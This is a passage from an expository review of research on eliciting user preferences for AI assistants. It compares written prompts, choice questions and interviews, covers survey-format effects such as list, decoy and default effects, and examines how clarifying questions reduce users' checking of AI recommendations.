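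This also helps explain why people were bad at judging which method suited them. Before making their new choices, they decided whether an AI should act for them based on their prompt or their earlier choices, and they picked the better method no more often than chance. In the April version, 59% went with their choices. The choices had an advantage of 4.5 points among these people and 4.1 points among those who preferred their prompt, so people's decisions were almost unrelated to which method suited them. Most people picked the method they believed would work better, but their beliefs were wrong. Those who picked the prompt expected it to win by 7.3 points. When people explained their decision, 77% mentioned the AI's ability and only 50% mentioned their own ability to communicate, which was the weaker of the two. An assistant therefore shouldn't rely on the traveller to know whether a text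 box or a set of questions would work better for her.

Lotteries differ from most goals in ways that favour choosing over writing instructions. Everything relevant about a lottery is on the screen, and the experiment also displayed summary figures such as the average payment. The new questions were similar to the old ones, and some had the stakes multiplied by ten. The economic formula in the table has two adjustable numbers for each person, one for caution and one for consistency, and it predicted as well as Claude did. A formula that simple would not describe what makes a trip or a research report good. In those cases, people can use a prompt to request something that none of the options contains, such as a step-free connection. But goals that involve more considerations are also harder to describe fully, so the lottery result could either overstate or understate how well prompts work compared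 with choices.

The experiment also used the same 13 questions for everyone. Choosing each question based on the earlier answers might reduce the number needed.

### GATE

An earlier experiment covered less tidy preferences. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, introduced generative active task elicitation, or GATE, in which a language model writes questions for the user and then uses the whole conversation to predict her decisions. They tested it on three tasks:

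- which online articles a person would want to read
- when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread
- which strings of text a person would accept as an email address.

GPT-4 generated one of three kinds of question. Yes-or-no questions were fairly general, such as whether the person enjoys articles about health. Open-ended questions called for a longer reply, such as a description of the person's hobbies and why they appeal. The third kind of question was about a made-up edge case, such as whether it is acceptable to steal bread from a large company that would hardly notice.

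For comparison, other participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. In the article task, two more groups labelled real articles as interesting or not, one using a random selection and the other a selection designed to cover varied topics. There were 388 participants, about 20 to 30 per group, and each had up to five minutes. Everyone then judged a set of new cases. The score was the increase in the probability that GPT-4 gave to a person's actual answers, compared with its predictions before it had any information about that person.

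GATE's questions beat written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when the score also rewarded learning quickly. The yes-or-no questions were the most dependable, doing better than paragraphs in all three tasks, although the groups were too small to establish this for the bread question. In the article task, GATE also did significantly better than either way of labelling real articles. The gains were smaller and less certain under a second measure, based only on whether GPT-4 ranked the cases correctly, not on how confident it was.

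In the email task, GPT-4 predicted slightly worse with participants' written paragraphs than with no information, though this may be noise. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu". People seem to produce a rule when asked for one, whether or not they follow it. Questions about invented edge cases were the only kind that clearly improved predictions in this task, perhaps because they made people look at specific addresses before committing to a rule.

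Participants also rated how mentally demanding the process was. They generally found GATE's questions no harder than writing a paragraph, and found labelling examples and answering yes-or-no questions easier.

### Closed against open questions

GATE comes close to a direct test of closed questions against open ones, because the same model asked both under the same time limit. Neither kind did better in every task. Yes-or-no questions did better than written paragraphs in all of them. Open-ended questions had their best result with articles, where they beat labelled examples by the widest margin. Open-ended questions also did better in the experiment with OPEN, which used news articles too, when GPT-4 made the predictions.

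Taste in articles doesn't break down into an obvious list of features. One participant answered an open question by describing how they use Reddit to fine-tune what they see, a detail that yes-or-no questions were unlikely to bring out. The rules for email addresses are closer to a checklist, so questions with fixed answers suit them.

However, people could type whatever they liked in response to GATE's closed questions. When GPT-4 asked about political articles, one participant said they tried to avoid politics but sometimes liked to read about it. Another answered "Yes" to a question about stealing bread for a starving child and added a reason. If they could only select yes or no, the first participant would have had to drop the qualification and the second the reason. GATE is therefore good evidence for asking specific questions that are easy to answer, but weaker evidence for limiting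 people to fixed options.

The comparisons between methods also relied on a June 2023 version of GPT-4 to write the questions and interpret the answers, and current models do both much better. The observations about people will probably hold up longer, because a better model doesn't make people any clearer about their own rules for email addresses.

Li and colleagues also repeated the experiment with language models simulating the participants. The methods ranked in roughly the same order as with real people for articles and emails, but not for the bread question. This is a reason to be cautious about the field's many results from simulated users, at least for moral preferences.

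### Saying what matters

People can also be wrong about which considerations drive their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), 50 people compared pairs of emails and picked the one they would rather have an AI draft. The emails differed in urgency, the effort they would take to write, the sender's importance and whether they were routine. Participants then ranked these four factors.

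People ranked urgency first on average, but it had almost no relation to their choices. Effort predicted those best. While choosing, people still cited urgency more than any other reason, in 20% of their explanations, and 66% of them mentioned it when looking back at the end. A rule that weighted the factors by people's rankings predicted 57.7% of the 750 choices. Equal weights predicted slightly more, 58.9%, and weights based on the choices themselves predicted 61.3%.

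All of these figures are low, since always giving the more common answer would score 55.2%. The rules also used the same weights for everybody, so they show how well a designer could serve a group, not how well an assistant could serve one person. And a ranking of four factors gives much less information than a written prompt. Still, an assistant might easily build in the same error. A traveller asked what matters most may say price, because people usually say that about flights, and then pay $300 to get home the same evening.

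### When written instructions do better

Writing prompts worked best in an experiment where people's preferences were general and examples accumulated slowly. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024), 37 people without programming experience built filters for YouTube comments about gun control. Everyone tried three methods for 15 minutes each: labelling comments as "keep" or "remove", writing keyword rules, and writing prompts for GPT-4. The researchers then tested each filter on 100 comments that its creator had already judged.

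The three kinds of filter were equally accurate overall. But people wanted to remove only about a third of the comments, so a filter could score well on accuracy by removing very little. Prompts caught about 20 percentage points more of the unwanted comments than labels did, and 23 more than rules. On F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of unwanted comments caught with the share of removals that were correct, prompts beat labels by 0.14 and rules by 0.11.

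Prompts improved quickly, reaching 95% of their best F1 score within five minutes on average, after which people struggled to improve them. Filters based on labels and rules started with lower scores and were still improving when time ran out.

This result conflicts with the lottery experiment less than it seems to. The comment study used the labels to train a conventional classifier, which had to learn from scratch what an insult is, but gave the prompts to GPT-4, which had already learned this. In the lottery experiment, Ellis and Huang gave both kinds of information to the same language model. Part of the prompts' advantage in the comment study may therefore come from GPT-4's earlier training. Repeating the study with a language model reading the labels would help test this.

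Participants' descriptions of the methods are more informative. They found labels easiest when they could recognize an unwanted comment but couldn't define it. Rules were easiest for blocking a specific topic, and prompts were easiest when they had a clear, general idea of what they wanted to remove. One participant trusted the algorithm to find trends in the labels more than they trusted themselves to describe those trends.

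### What an interview adds

An interview lets people explain more than a prompt does, and its questions help them do it. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), a large majority of respondents said that an interview with an AI captured their views much better than a standard survey did. But people can feel better understood without their choices being easier to predict.

Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, tested the second. A language model interviewed 46 adults in writing for about an hour, asking ten open-ended questions about different areas of their psychology, then three to five follow-up questions. The participants then responded to 25 dilemmas, such as how to divide money or which of two obligations to honour. GPT-5 read the interviews and predicted the responses.

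With the interview, the model was right 40.0% of the time, compared with 39.2% without any information about the person. Giving the most common answer among the other participants would have scored 40.7%. The confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than about three points. Follow-up questions tailored to the person did no better than four fixed ones. Another model examined the errors and found that in 85% of them, the interview contained nothing that could have distinguished the person's answer from the alternatives.

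The interviews did provide some information about personality, raising the share of people whose personality type GPT-5 could name within two guesses from 33% to 54%. But knowing that someone is conscientious isn't enough to predict whether they would break a promise to help a friend. The interviewer never asked about the kinds of trade-off in the dilemmas, so the result is weak evidence about interviews on a narrower subject. A ten-minute conversation about flights, for example, would surely help an assistant book one. Su and colleagues also cite earlier work in which two-hour interviews predicted survey answers well, and a preregistered comparison in which adaptive AI interviews predicted marketing ratings no better than fixed questionnaires.

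The study didn't test whether people's answers to some of the dilemmas could predict their answers to the rest. That test would have shown whether choices can predict answers that the interviews couldn't, or whether answers to moral dilemmas are hard to predict from any information.

### Skill at instructing an AI

If instructions are hard to write, people who write them well will get better service. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra measured how large such differences can be. Each participant wrote one prompt for a buyer's AI agent and one for a seller's, and the agents bargained over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could pay $22,000 elsewhere, so each pair of agents had $4,000 to divide. Participants earned a bonus based on how much of the $4,000 their agents won, and they could run as many practice negotiations as they liked.

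Everybody had the same goal, so differences in taste couldn't explain the differences in results. Yet outcomes varied at least as much as when people bargained in person. Characteristics of the prompt writers, including gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no information about these characteristics. Using a better model made little difference. The researchers call skill at instructing agents "machine fluency" and warn that it could become a new source of inequality.

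Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found that instructions had less effect. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for under ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, and agents then spent a week trading the employees' real belongings. Some employees asked for hard bargaining and others for friendliness, but these instructions made no significant difference to what they paid or received once asking prices were taken into account. The choice of model mattered more, with the larger Claude Opus 4.5 selling the same item for $2.68 more on average than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

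The two projects differ in who did the difficult writing. Imas and colleagues had people write a whole strategy, while Anthropic's employees supplied facts, such as an asking price, in response to questions. A good set of questions may make the outcome depend less on the user's skill, but 69 volunteers at an AI company are a poor sample for testing that. The interviews also missed things, and one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

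Choice questions wouldn't remove these inequalities altogether. In the lottery experiment, an analysis covering both methods found that people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were easier to predict, by about four points per standard deviation. The two AIs also tended to predict the same people badly. Although choosing is easier than writing, it is still hard for an AI to learn from inconsistent choices.

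### Using both

Choices are most useful for trade-offs between things the system already knows about, such as how much extra fare it is worth paying to save an hour. Few people can put an accurate number on that, and their rankings of what matters can mislead. Written instructions work better for firm requirements, for general rules the person is sure of, and for facts that the person's choices wouldn't reveal. Open questions are best at the start, when neither the person nor the system knows which features matter. PReF's trial fits this pattern, but it compared personalised responses only with ordinary ones, so it can't show whether a written prompt would have done as well.

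Ellis and Huang tested giving the models both the prompt and the choices. Claude did worse with both than with the choices alone, 72% against 75%. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 66% of the time, although the choices were the better guide. GPT-5.4 followed the choices more often than Claude did, in 48% of such cases, and did about as well with both as with the choices alone.

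Explicit instructions should often take priority. If a traveller writes that she can't use stairs, no pattern in her past bookings should overrule her. But if she writes "I like safe bets", that is her theory about herself, and the system should treat it as weaker evidence of what she wants. A model that receives both kinds of sentence in one prompt has to tell them apart.

Adding conversation to examples has helped modestly elsewhere. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, predicted how 30 people would rate photographs. Their baseline learned from each person's ratings of up to 255 other photographs. Their full system also interviewed the person about their tastes and used a language model to suggest features to consider, such as the mood of a scene. These additions reduced the average error by 2.3%, from 0.561 to 0.549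 on a five-point scale, with the largest improvement for the photographs people liked most. After so many ratings, an interview had little left to add, but it might help more with a new user who has rated only five photographs.

Letting the system turn choices into text is a more promising combination. The prompts Claude wrote predicted people's lottery choices almost as well as the choices themselves did, and users could read and correct them, as they can with CLIPR's rules. Nobody in that experiment edited Claude's prompts, so we don't yet know whether people would improve them or put their mistaken theories back in. Participants in the comment study instead added examples to their prompts by pasting in comments that their filter had misjudged.

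When a user's written instructions and choices disagree, the assistant can also use the disagreement to decide what to ask. Suppose the traveller wrote "cheapest", but has picked the shorter journey in three of four comparisons. The assistant should check with her before following either, for example by showing her two real flights and asking whether arriving the same evening is worth $300 to her.

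## How the question format affects people's answers and checking

The other options the assistant shows the traveller may affect whether she pays $300 more to arrive the same evening. The response models described earlier assume that the options reveal her preferences without changing them. Survey researchers can test that assumption by asking two similar groups the same question and giving only one group a list of answers.

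### What a list leaves out

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran some of the best-known experiments of this kind. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, report one in which people said what they would most prefer in a job:

| Answer | With a list | In their own words |
|---|---|---|
| Important work, a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% ("stimulating work") |
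| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| High income | 12.4% | About the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | About the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | Somewhat lower |
| Satisfaction, liking the job | Not listed | 17.0% |
| Pleasant or enjoyable work | Not listed | 15.4% |
| Working conditions | Not listed | 14.9% |

Of the people who saw the list, 99% chose from it, but nearly 60% of the answers people gave in their own words didn't match any of its five options. Many people who would have said "enjoyable work" probably settled for the option about important work because it came closest. Schuman and Presser then rewrote the list using the answers to the open question. The new list still covered only 58% of what people said in their own words.

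The gap can be much larger. When Schuman and Presser asked what best prepares children for life, 61.5% of people given a list picked "To think for themselves", but only 4.6% of those without a list gave that kind of answer.

*Writing Survey Questions*, a guide from the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, describes a similar experiment after the 2008 presidential election. Interviewers asked voters which issue had mattered most to their vote. Of those given a list of five issues, 58% chose the economy, compared with 35% of those who answered without a list. Since the two groups were comparable, at least about 40% of the people who picked the economy from the list would probably have said something else without it.

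The list also hid more about McCain voters than about Obama voters. According to Pew Research Center's *Increase in Early Voting*, the original report on the survey, offering a list raised the economy's share from 50% to 68% among Obama voters and from 18% to 46% among McCain voters. Without a list, 8% of McCain voters named taxes or the redistribution of income, more than named the Iraq war or health care, which were both on the list. Conversely, 6% of voters chose energy policy when it was on the list, but less than half of one percent named it when it wasn't.

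Voters who heard the list could also name an issue that wasn't on it, much like choosing "Other" in Claude Code. Only 8% did, although 43% of answers to the open question weren't on the list. An "Other" option may bring out only about a fifth of the answers that a list omits, which makes it a weak safeguard for the traveller who needs a step-free connection.

People's own words are not always the better guide, though. An open question measures what comes to mind, and a list can remind people of something they care about but forgot to mention. Kalton and Schuman cite indirect evidence that answers to a well-made closed question are sometimes more valid. Schuman (2012), in *Comment on David Moore's "What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us (Or Not!)"*, rejects both "survey fundamentalism", which takes the percentages literally, and "survey cynicism", which dismisses them as worthless.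 A system that learns from a choice question should likewise treat the answer as evidence about the listed options, and as far weaker evidence about anything else.

Lists also produce answers from people who have no opinion. In two of Schuman and Presser's experiments, 30% of people gave a view on proposed laws that few, if any, could have heard of. An explicit "no opinion" option reduced this to 10% or less. If an assistant asks the traveller to choose between two airline alliances she has never thought about, she may well pick one, and the system will then use a guess to update its estimate of her preferences.

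Closed questions do have practical advantages. Pew Research Center notes that fewer people skip them, both online and by phone. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a video game with 130 players. Half chose preset lines when talking to the game's characters, and half typed their own to characters run by a language model. Players who typed put more effort into wording what they said (4.7 against 3.6 on the study's scale) but felt more autonomy (5.7 against 5.1). They also found the game less usable and trusted it less, though overall enjoyment did not differ significantly. The replies came from different systems, so some of these differences may not be due to typing. Players' preferences also depended on the task. The typing group most often named telling a partner where to put boxes as the task least suited to typing,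 because a few fixed instructions would have been enough. The other group most often named designing a poster as the task least suited to preset lines.

### Adding, moving or preselecting an option

A list of options can change people's choices even when it includes what they want. Suppose travellers who value an hour at $100 choose between a $500 flight that takes nine hours and an $800 flight that takes six. They like the flights equally, so half choose each. The assistant then adds an $850 flight that takes seven hours, which nobody should want because the $800 flight is cheaper and faster.

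Logistic choice allows a few people to pick the new flight by mistake. If utility is in hundreds of dollars and γ is 1, the new flight is worth 1.5 less than either of the others, which gives the shares in the third column. The last column uses invented numbers to show what researchers call the decoy effect:

| Flight | Two flights | Three flights, logistic choice | Three flights, decoy effect |
|---|---|---|---|
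| $500, nine hours | 50% | 45% | 38% |
| $800, six hours | 50% | 45% | 60% |
| $850, seven hours | – | 10% | 2% |

The decoy makes the $800 flight look better because the two are easy to compare and the $800 flight is clearly the better one. The logistic model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, so the ratio between the first two flights' shares should stay at 1 to 1 when the decoy is added. Instead it becomes about 1.6 to 1, which violates the assumption. The example also violates a weaker assumption called regularity, that adding an option never increases the share of an existing one. A more complicated pattern of random errors can explain a change in the ratio, but it can't explain the $800 flight's rise from 50% to 60% if each person's utilities stay fixed and the errors don't depend on the list.

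A system that fits the logistic model to the last column will estimate that an hour is worth about $115 to these travellers. If the decoy had instead been a $550 flight that took ten hours, the same effect in the other direction would have produced an estimate of about $85 for the same travellers.

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto demonstrated the decoy effect in 1982. In an experiment that Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky published in 1992, 36% of people chose a good pen over $6 in cash. When the researchers added a less attractive pen, only 2% took it, but the share choosing the good pen rose to 46%. But Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014) that the effect was much harder to produce when people saw pictures or experienced the products than when they read numbers in a table. Unfortunately, an assistant would normally present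 fares and journey times in a table of numbers.

Simonson and Tversky also showed that people favour an option because it lies between two extremes, which is called the compromise effect. Buyers split evenly between cameras priced at about $170 and $240. When the researchers added one at $470, 57% chose the $240 camera, 22% the cheapest and 21% the most expensive. An assistant can avoid decoys by removing any flight that is worse than another in every respect. The shortlist method described earlier would leave out such a flight anyway, because it adds nothing to a shortlist's value. The compromise effect is harder to avoid, since the extreme option may be exactly what some travellers want. The effect may also be partly reasonable, because someone who knows little about cameras might use the range of prices to guess what a decent one costs.

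The wording of an option matters too. In a 2002 Pew poll, 52% of people wanted President Bush to focus on domestic policy and 34% on foreign policy. When the poll offered "the war on terrorism" instead of foreign policy, 33% chose domestic policy and 52% chose the war on terrorism. Similarly, people may answer differently when an assistant asks them to choose between "lower fare" and "comfort" than when it asks them to choose between "lower fare" and "enough legroom to sleep".

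People also tend to favour the first option when they read a list and the last when they hear it, according to Pew Research Center. The effect is often small. Experiments reviewed by Kalton and Schuman found an advantage of around two percentage points for the first of several spoken options, which was barely statistically significant. Pew shuffles many of its lists, which spreads the bias evenly over the options but doesn't remove it. That works for a poll of thousands of people, but a traveller who answers once sees only one order, so shuffling only randomises which option benefits. The system could instead allow for position in its response model. For example, adding 0.08 to the first option's score turns an even split between two options into 52% and 48%.

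Order can matter far more in a series of questions. One survey experiment asked whether a family's income was more than $5,000, then $7,500, and so on up to $25,000, until the person said no. In this version, 37.5% of families reported incomes of at least $15,000. Another version started at $25,000 and went down until the person said yes, and the figure was 63.7%. The answers differed this much even though people might be expected to know their income. An assistant that asks whether saving an hour is worth $25, then $50, then $100 might get a much lower value than one that starts at $200 and works down.

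Earlier questions on a different subject can also influence an answer. In a December 2008 Pew poll, 88% of people who had just rated President Bush said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 78% of those who hadn't. This is a problem for adaptive protocols, which ask different people different questions. Two travellers with the same preferences may give different answers because one of them has just answered a question about delays.

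Preselecting an option usually has a stronger effect than putting it first. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people to imagine moving to a state with a particular rule on organ donation. 42% chose to be donors when they had to sign up, 82% when they were donors unless they opted out, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. People may keep a default because changing it takes effort or because they take it as a recommendation. An assistant that puts its favourite option first, labels it "recommended" and preselects it encourages people in three ways to choose it.

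The assistant also learns less from an answer it has preselected. In the first section's example, time-first travellers answered "a longer journey" 80% of the time and price-first travellers 10%, a ratio of 8. Suppose the assistant preselects that answer and half of each group leave it in place regardless of preference. Time-first travellers now give it 90% of the time and price-first travellers 55%, a ratio of only 1.6. But if a traveller changes the default to another answer, her choice is as informative as before. A system that uses defaults should therefore give more weight to a changed answer than to an unchanged one.

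### Preferences that form during the question

These effects are errors only if the traveller had a definite preference before the assistant asked. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued that people often have none and construct one while answering, using whatever the question makes prominent. Slovic set out this view in *The Construction of Preference* (1995).

The best-known evidence comes from preference reversals, which Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in 1971. A typical pair of bets looks like this:

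- **Safe bet:** a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, otherwise lose $1
- **Long shot:** an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, otherwise lose $1.50

Suppose a safe bet and a long shot are both worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the safe bet but set a higher minimum price for selling the long shot. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 73% of the 173 participants priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. One explanation is that people start from the largest possible win when they set a price, but focus more on the chance of winning when they choose.

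No fixed utility function explains both answers, because someone who prefers the safe bet should also put a higher price on it. Random errors don't explain the pattern well either, because they should produce reversals in both directions, and the opposite reversal was much less common. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected a flaw in the psychologists' methods and repeated the experiment in 1979 with real payments and other controls, but the reversals persisted.

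A preference protocol that mixes formats could run into the same problem. A traveller might choose the cheaper of two flights, then name a price for saving an hour that implies she should have chosen the faster one. In the planning method that Wang and colleagues call "preference construction", the system does the constructing. They assume that the person already has a fixed utility function and that her answers differ from it only through random errors. Asking more questions narrows the system's estimate of her preferences, but if the format has shaped all her answers in the same way, the estimate may narrow around a preference that another format would not have produced.

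Some preferences are much more stable than this. A vegetarian, for example, doesn't decide again at every meal whether to eat meat. Lichtenstein and Slovic expected people to construct preferences mainly when the options are unfamiliar, when they have to trade off conflicting goals, and when they have to turn feelings into numbers. In the survey about work, the shares of people who named pay and job security were almost the same with and without a list, but the shares who named accomplishment and advancement changed greatly.

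Plott later argued that people discover stable preferences through practice and feedback. In support, James Cox and Grether reported in 1996 that choices and prices became much more consistent after people had repeatedly traded the bets in certain auctions. Someone who flies every month has had more of this kind of practice with layovers than someone who flies once in ten years. Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, in which 13 choices predicted the next 13 fairly well, also suggests some stability. But all its questions had the same format, so it could not show whether people would be as consistent across formats.

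An assistant could test this by asking about the same trade-off in two ways. If the traveller chooses the $800 flight and later says she would pay $300 to save three hours, the assistant has good reason to trust her answer. If her answers conflict, a third question may not resolve the conflict. The assistant would do better to show her what each flight involves, such as when she would have to get up and when she would be home.

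### Less checking after a question

Questions can also affect what people do after the assistant finishes. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether people check an AI's recommendation less carefully after answering clarifying questions. They recruited 180 people online and gave each three of six everyday tasks, such as planning a trip to New York, renting a flat or buying a smart lock.

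Every task had three parts, each with a strict requirement and an open preference. For the smart lock, the requirement was that installation happen within a week, and the preference was whether to fit the lock oneself or pay someone. Half the participants received a recommendation straight away. The other half first answered two questions about two of the three parts. Each question had two options that described an advantage and a drawback. One option was to fit the lock yourself, "but your problem if the door sticks".

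Each participant saw one correct recommendation and two that each broke one requirement. The faulty recommendations still followed the preferences the participant had just expressed. For example, someone who wanted to fit the lock herself got a plan for fitting it herself, but with a bracket that would take two weeks to arrive. The list of requirements stayed on the screen, so people could find the fault by comparing the list with the recommendation, which was about 200 words long. They then either accepted the recommendation unchanged or selected parts to change and wrote a request.

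| Recommendation | Accepted without questions | Accepted after two questions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46% | 60% |
| Correct | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty | 39% | 52% |
| Fault in a part the questions covered | – | 60% |
| Fault in the other part | – | 43% |

All these differences between the two groups were statistically significant, as was the difference between the last two rows. The group with questions accepted faulty recommendations more often, and nearly all of the increase came from faults in parts that the questions had covered. When the fault was elsewhere, people in this group accepted the recommendation 43% of the time, close to the 39% in the group without questions. People also named the fault in their requests less often when a question had covered that part (23% of cases compared with 37%).

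The questions made people read and judge recommendations faster. They spent an average of 55 seconds reading each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds in the other group, and 60 seconds instead of 81 on the page where they judged it. They also read correct recommendations faster, so missing the faults doesn't fully explain the difference. Afterwards, they felt that the assistant understood them better, were more satisfied with it, and saw less need to double-check its plans.

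Several other differences pointed the same way but were not statistically significant:

| Measure | Without questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Left the faulty paragraph unchanged | 57% | 66% |
| Named the fault in a request | 38% | 30% |
| Said later that they had noticed the fault | 50% | 40% |
| Said later that they had noticed or suspected it | 73% | 63% |
| Opened at least one source | 46% | 37% |
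| Confidence in a faulty recommendation, out of 100 | 57 | 63 |

Ratings of trust, usefulness and mental effort did not differ significantly either. People accepted more faulty recommendations after questions, but the study does not show that they became worse at spotting faults. The gap between how often people accepted correct and faulty recommendations was about the same in both groups, at 24 percentage points with questions and 22 without, so people seem to have become more willing to accept recommendations of either kind. People who later said they had only suspected a problem had left the faulty paragraph unchanged 90% of the time.

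Some of this extra acceptance was reasonable. Without questions, the system picked one of the two preference options at random for each of the three parts. If people's preferences were evenly split and independent, such a recommendation would match all three one time in eight, compared with one time in two after two questions. After the questions, people did ask for preference-based changes less often, in 11% of cases instead of 19%.

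Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the assistant makes mistakes and how much harm they do. Two-thirds of the recommendations in the experiment were faulty. If only 10 out of 100 were faulty and people accepted each kind at the same rates as in the study, the questions would lead them to accept 13.5 more correct recommendations and 1.3 more faulty ones. The questions would still do more harm than good if accepting a faulty recommendation were more than about ten times as harmful as accepting a correct one was helpful. A nonrefundable ticket with an impossible connection would be that harmful, though an unsuitable restaurant might not be.

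Zheng and colleagues offer two main explanations. When the assistant asks about something and then uses the answer, people may feel the matter is settled. Or they may read a paragraph less critically because it matches what they wanted. The study can't separate these explanations, because each answer changed both the conversation and the recommendation. Another experiment could separate them by giving one group recommendations that match preferences they had stated weeks earlier, without asking any questions that day.

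The tasks also had no real consequences, and everyone who finished and passed the attention checks received the same bonus, so people might check their own travel plans more carefully. On the other hand, the faults were fairly easy to find. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement, but only one found a factual error that contradicted the sources.

The traveller in a wheelchair could easily face this problem. Suppose she tells the assistant that she can't use stairs, and it asks whether she prefers a short or a long connection. She picks a long one, and it finds her a three-hour connection at an airport where passengers have to walk down steps to the tarmac. Because the plan matches her answer, she may be less likely to notice that it requires her to use stairs.

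### Design measures

Most of the measures that follow from these findings have some support from surveys or choice experiments, but researchers have yet to test many of them with AI assistants.

| Measure | Tested? | Result or remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ask an open question before showing a list | In surveys | If the list comes first, people often repeat ideas from it |
| Base the list on people's own words | In surveys | Still misses many answers |
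| Add "Other" | In surveys | Few people use it |
| Add "no preference" | In surveys | Removes many answers that are only guesses |
| Ask about each item instead of "select all that apply" | In surveys | More accurate, but takes longer |
| Remove options that are worse in every respect | In choice experiments | Prevents decoys but not compromise effects |
| Ask about important trade-offs in two formats | Not as a safeguard | Uses up an extra question |
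| Check the finished plan against every stated requirement | Not in this setting | Depends on the system having the relevant facts |
| Show which requirements the system has checked | Not in this setting | May make people check even less |
| Ask the user to compare the plan with her requirements | Only with other AI advice | Takes effort and may become routine |

Schuman and Presser, quoted in Effortmark's *Book review*, recommended comparing open and closed versions of any new question on values or problems. The developer of a travel assistant could do the same by asking a few hundred customers to say in their own words what matters in a flight, then checking how many answers fit the planned options. If step-free access comes up only twice, it may not belong in a list of four options, but the assistant could still ask an open question such as "Is there anything you need on this trip?" before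 it shows the list.

The last three measures in the table are proposals from Zheng and colleagues, who did not test them. They suggest concentrating automatic checks on the parts of a plan that the assistant has asked about, because users are least likely to catch mistakes there. They also warn that only marking a topic as "covered" could strengthen the impression that it needs no further checking. A more useful message would separate what the assistant has confirmed from what it has assumed, so that the traveller knows what to check before she pays: "The connection is three hours, as you asked. I couldn't confirm that it's step-free."

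## Whether choices can express the full range of human needs

An AI assistant can check whether a flight meets a traveller's requirements only if it knows them. Her answers to multiple-choice questions show which options she prefers, but her preferences can differ from her needs.

### Preferences, values, welfare and needs

A preference ranks one option above another. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls preference a "thin" concept because the ranking leaves out the reasons for it. A traveller may prefer the train to the plane because she likes trains, fears flying or wants to reduce her emissions, but her preference is the same in each case.

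*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines values as criteria that people use in choices and that are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may look for one that is open that evening and intimate enough for a real conversation. Intimacy reflects a value the person wants to honour, while the opening hours are only a practical condition.

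Welfare is how well her life goes for her. A need is something she requires to live or live well, whether or not she wants it. These often coincide, but they can come apart:

| Pair | A case where they differ |
|---|---|
| Preference and value | She values evenings with her children but keeps choosing work trips because her colleagues do |
| Preference and welfare | She gives up the last seat to a stranger who is going to a funeral. She gets what she prefers and has a miserable night |
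| Welfare and need | A roomier seat makes the trip more pleasant, but she can manage without it |
| Preference and need | She has to walk around on a long flight to avoid a blood clot, but she would rather sleep |

The word "need" is powerful partly because it seems to rule out alternatives. Watkins and Human (2022) point out in *Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence* that "I need coffee" implies that tea won't do. Brock and Miller (2019) note in *Needs in moral and political philosophy* that claims about needs often carry great weight in everyday moral and political talk, although philosophers disagree about the role they should play in moral reasoning.

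A companion paper, *Needs and Artificial Intelligence* (Human and Watkins, 2022), separates needs from satisfiers, the things that meet them. Bread, rice and pizza can all satisfy a need for nutrition, and one dinner with friends can satisfy several needs at once. The options in a choice question are nearly always satisfiers. Suppose the traveller picks a flight with a three-hour layover because she has to take her medicine with a hot meal. The system infers that she likes long layovers, although a short connection with a hot meal on board would have suited her just as well.

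### Lists of needs and capabilities

With a complete list of human needs, a developer could check whether the questions leave anything out. Several people have proposed such lists:

| Author | Entries | Order of priority |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham Maslow, psychologist, 1943 | Bodily needs, safety, love, esteem, self-actualisation (fulfilling one's potential) | Roughly as listed |
| Manfred Max-Neef, economist, 1980s | Subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, leisure, creation, identity, freedom | None, except that subsistence comes first |
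| Martha Nussbaum, philosopher, 2000 | Life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; other species; play; control over one's environment | None, but everyone should have a minimum of each |

Max-Neef held that human needs are the same in every culture and period, and that only the ways of meeting them, which he called satisfiers, change. Nussbaum's list contains capabilities, an idea she shares with the economist Amartya Sen. A capability is something a person is actually able to do or be. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but only the person who is fasting could eat more.

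Sen declined to endorse a fixed list, arguing that the right list depends on its purpose and that people should settle it through public discussion instead of leaving it to theorists. Nussbaum replied that without a list, nobody can say what a government owes its citizens. She keeps the entries abstract so that each society can fill in the details, and she leaves the list open to revision. The list protects opportunities without forcing anyone to use them.

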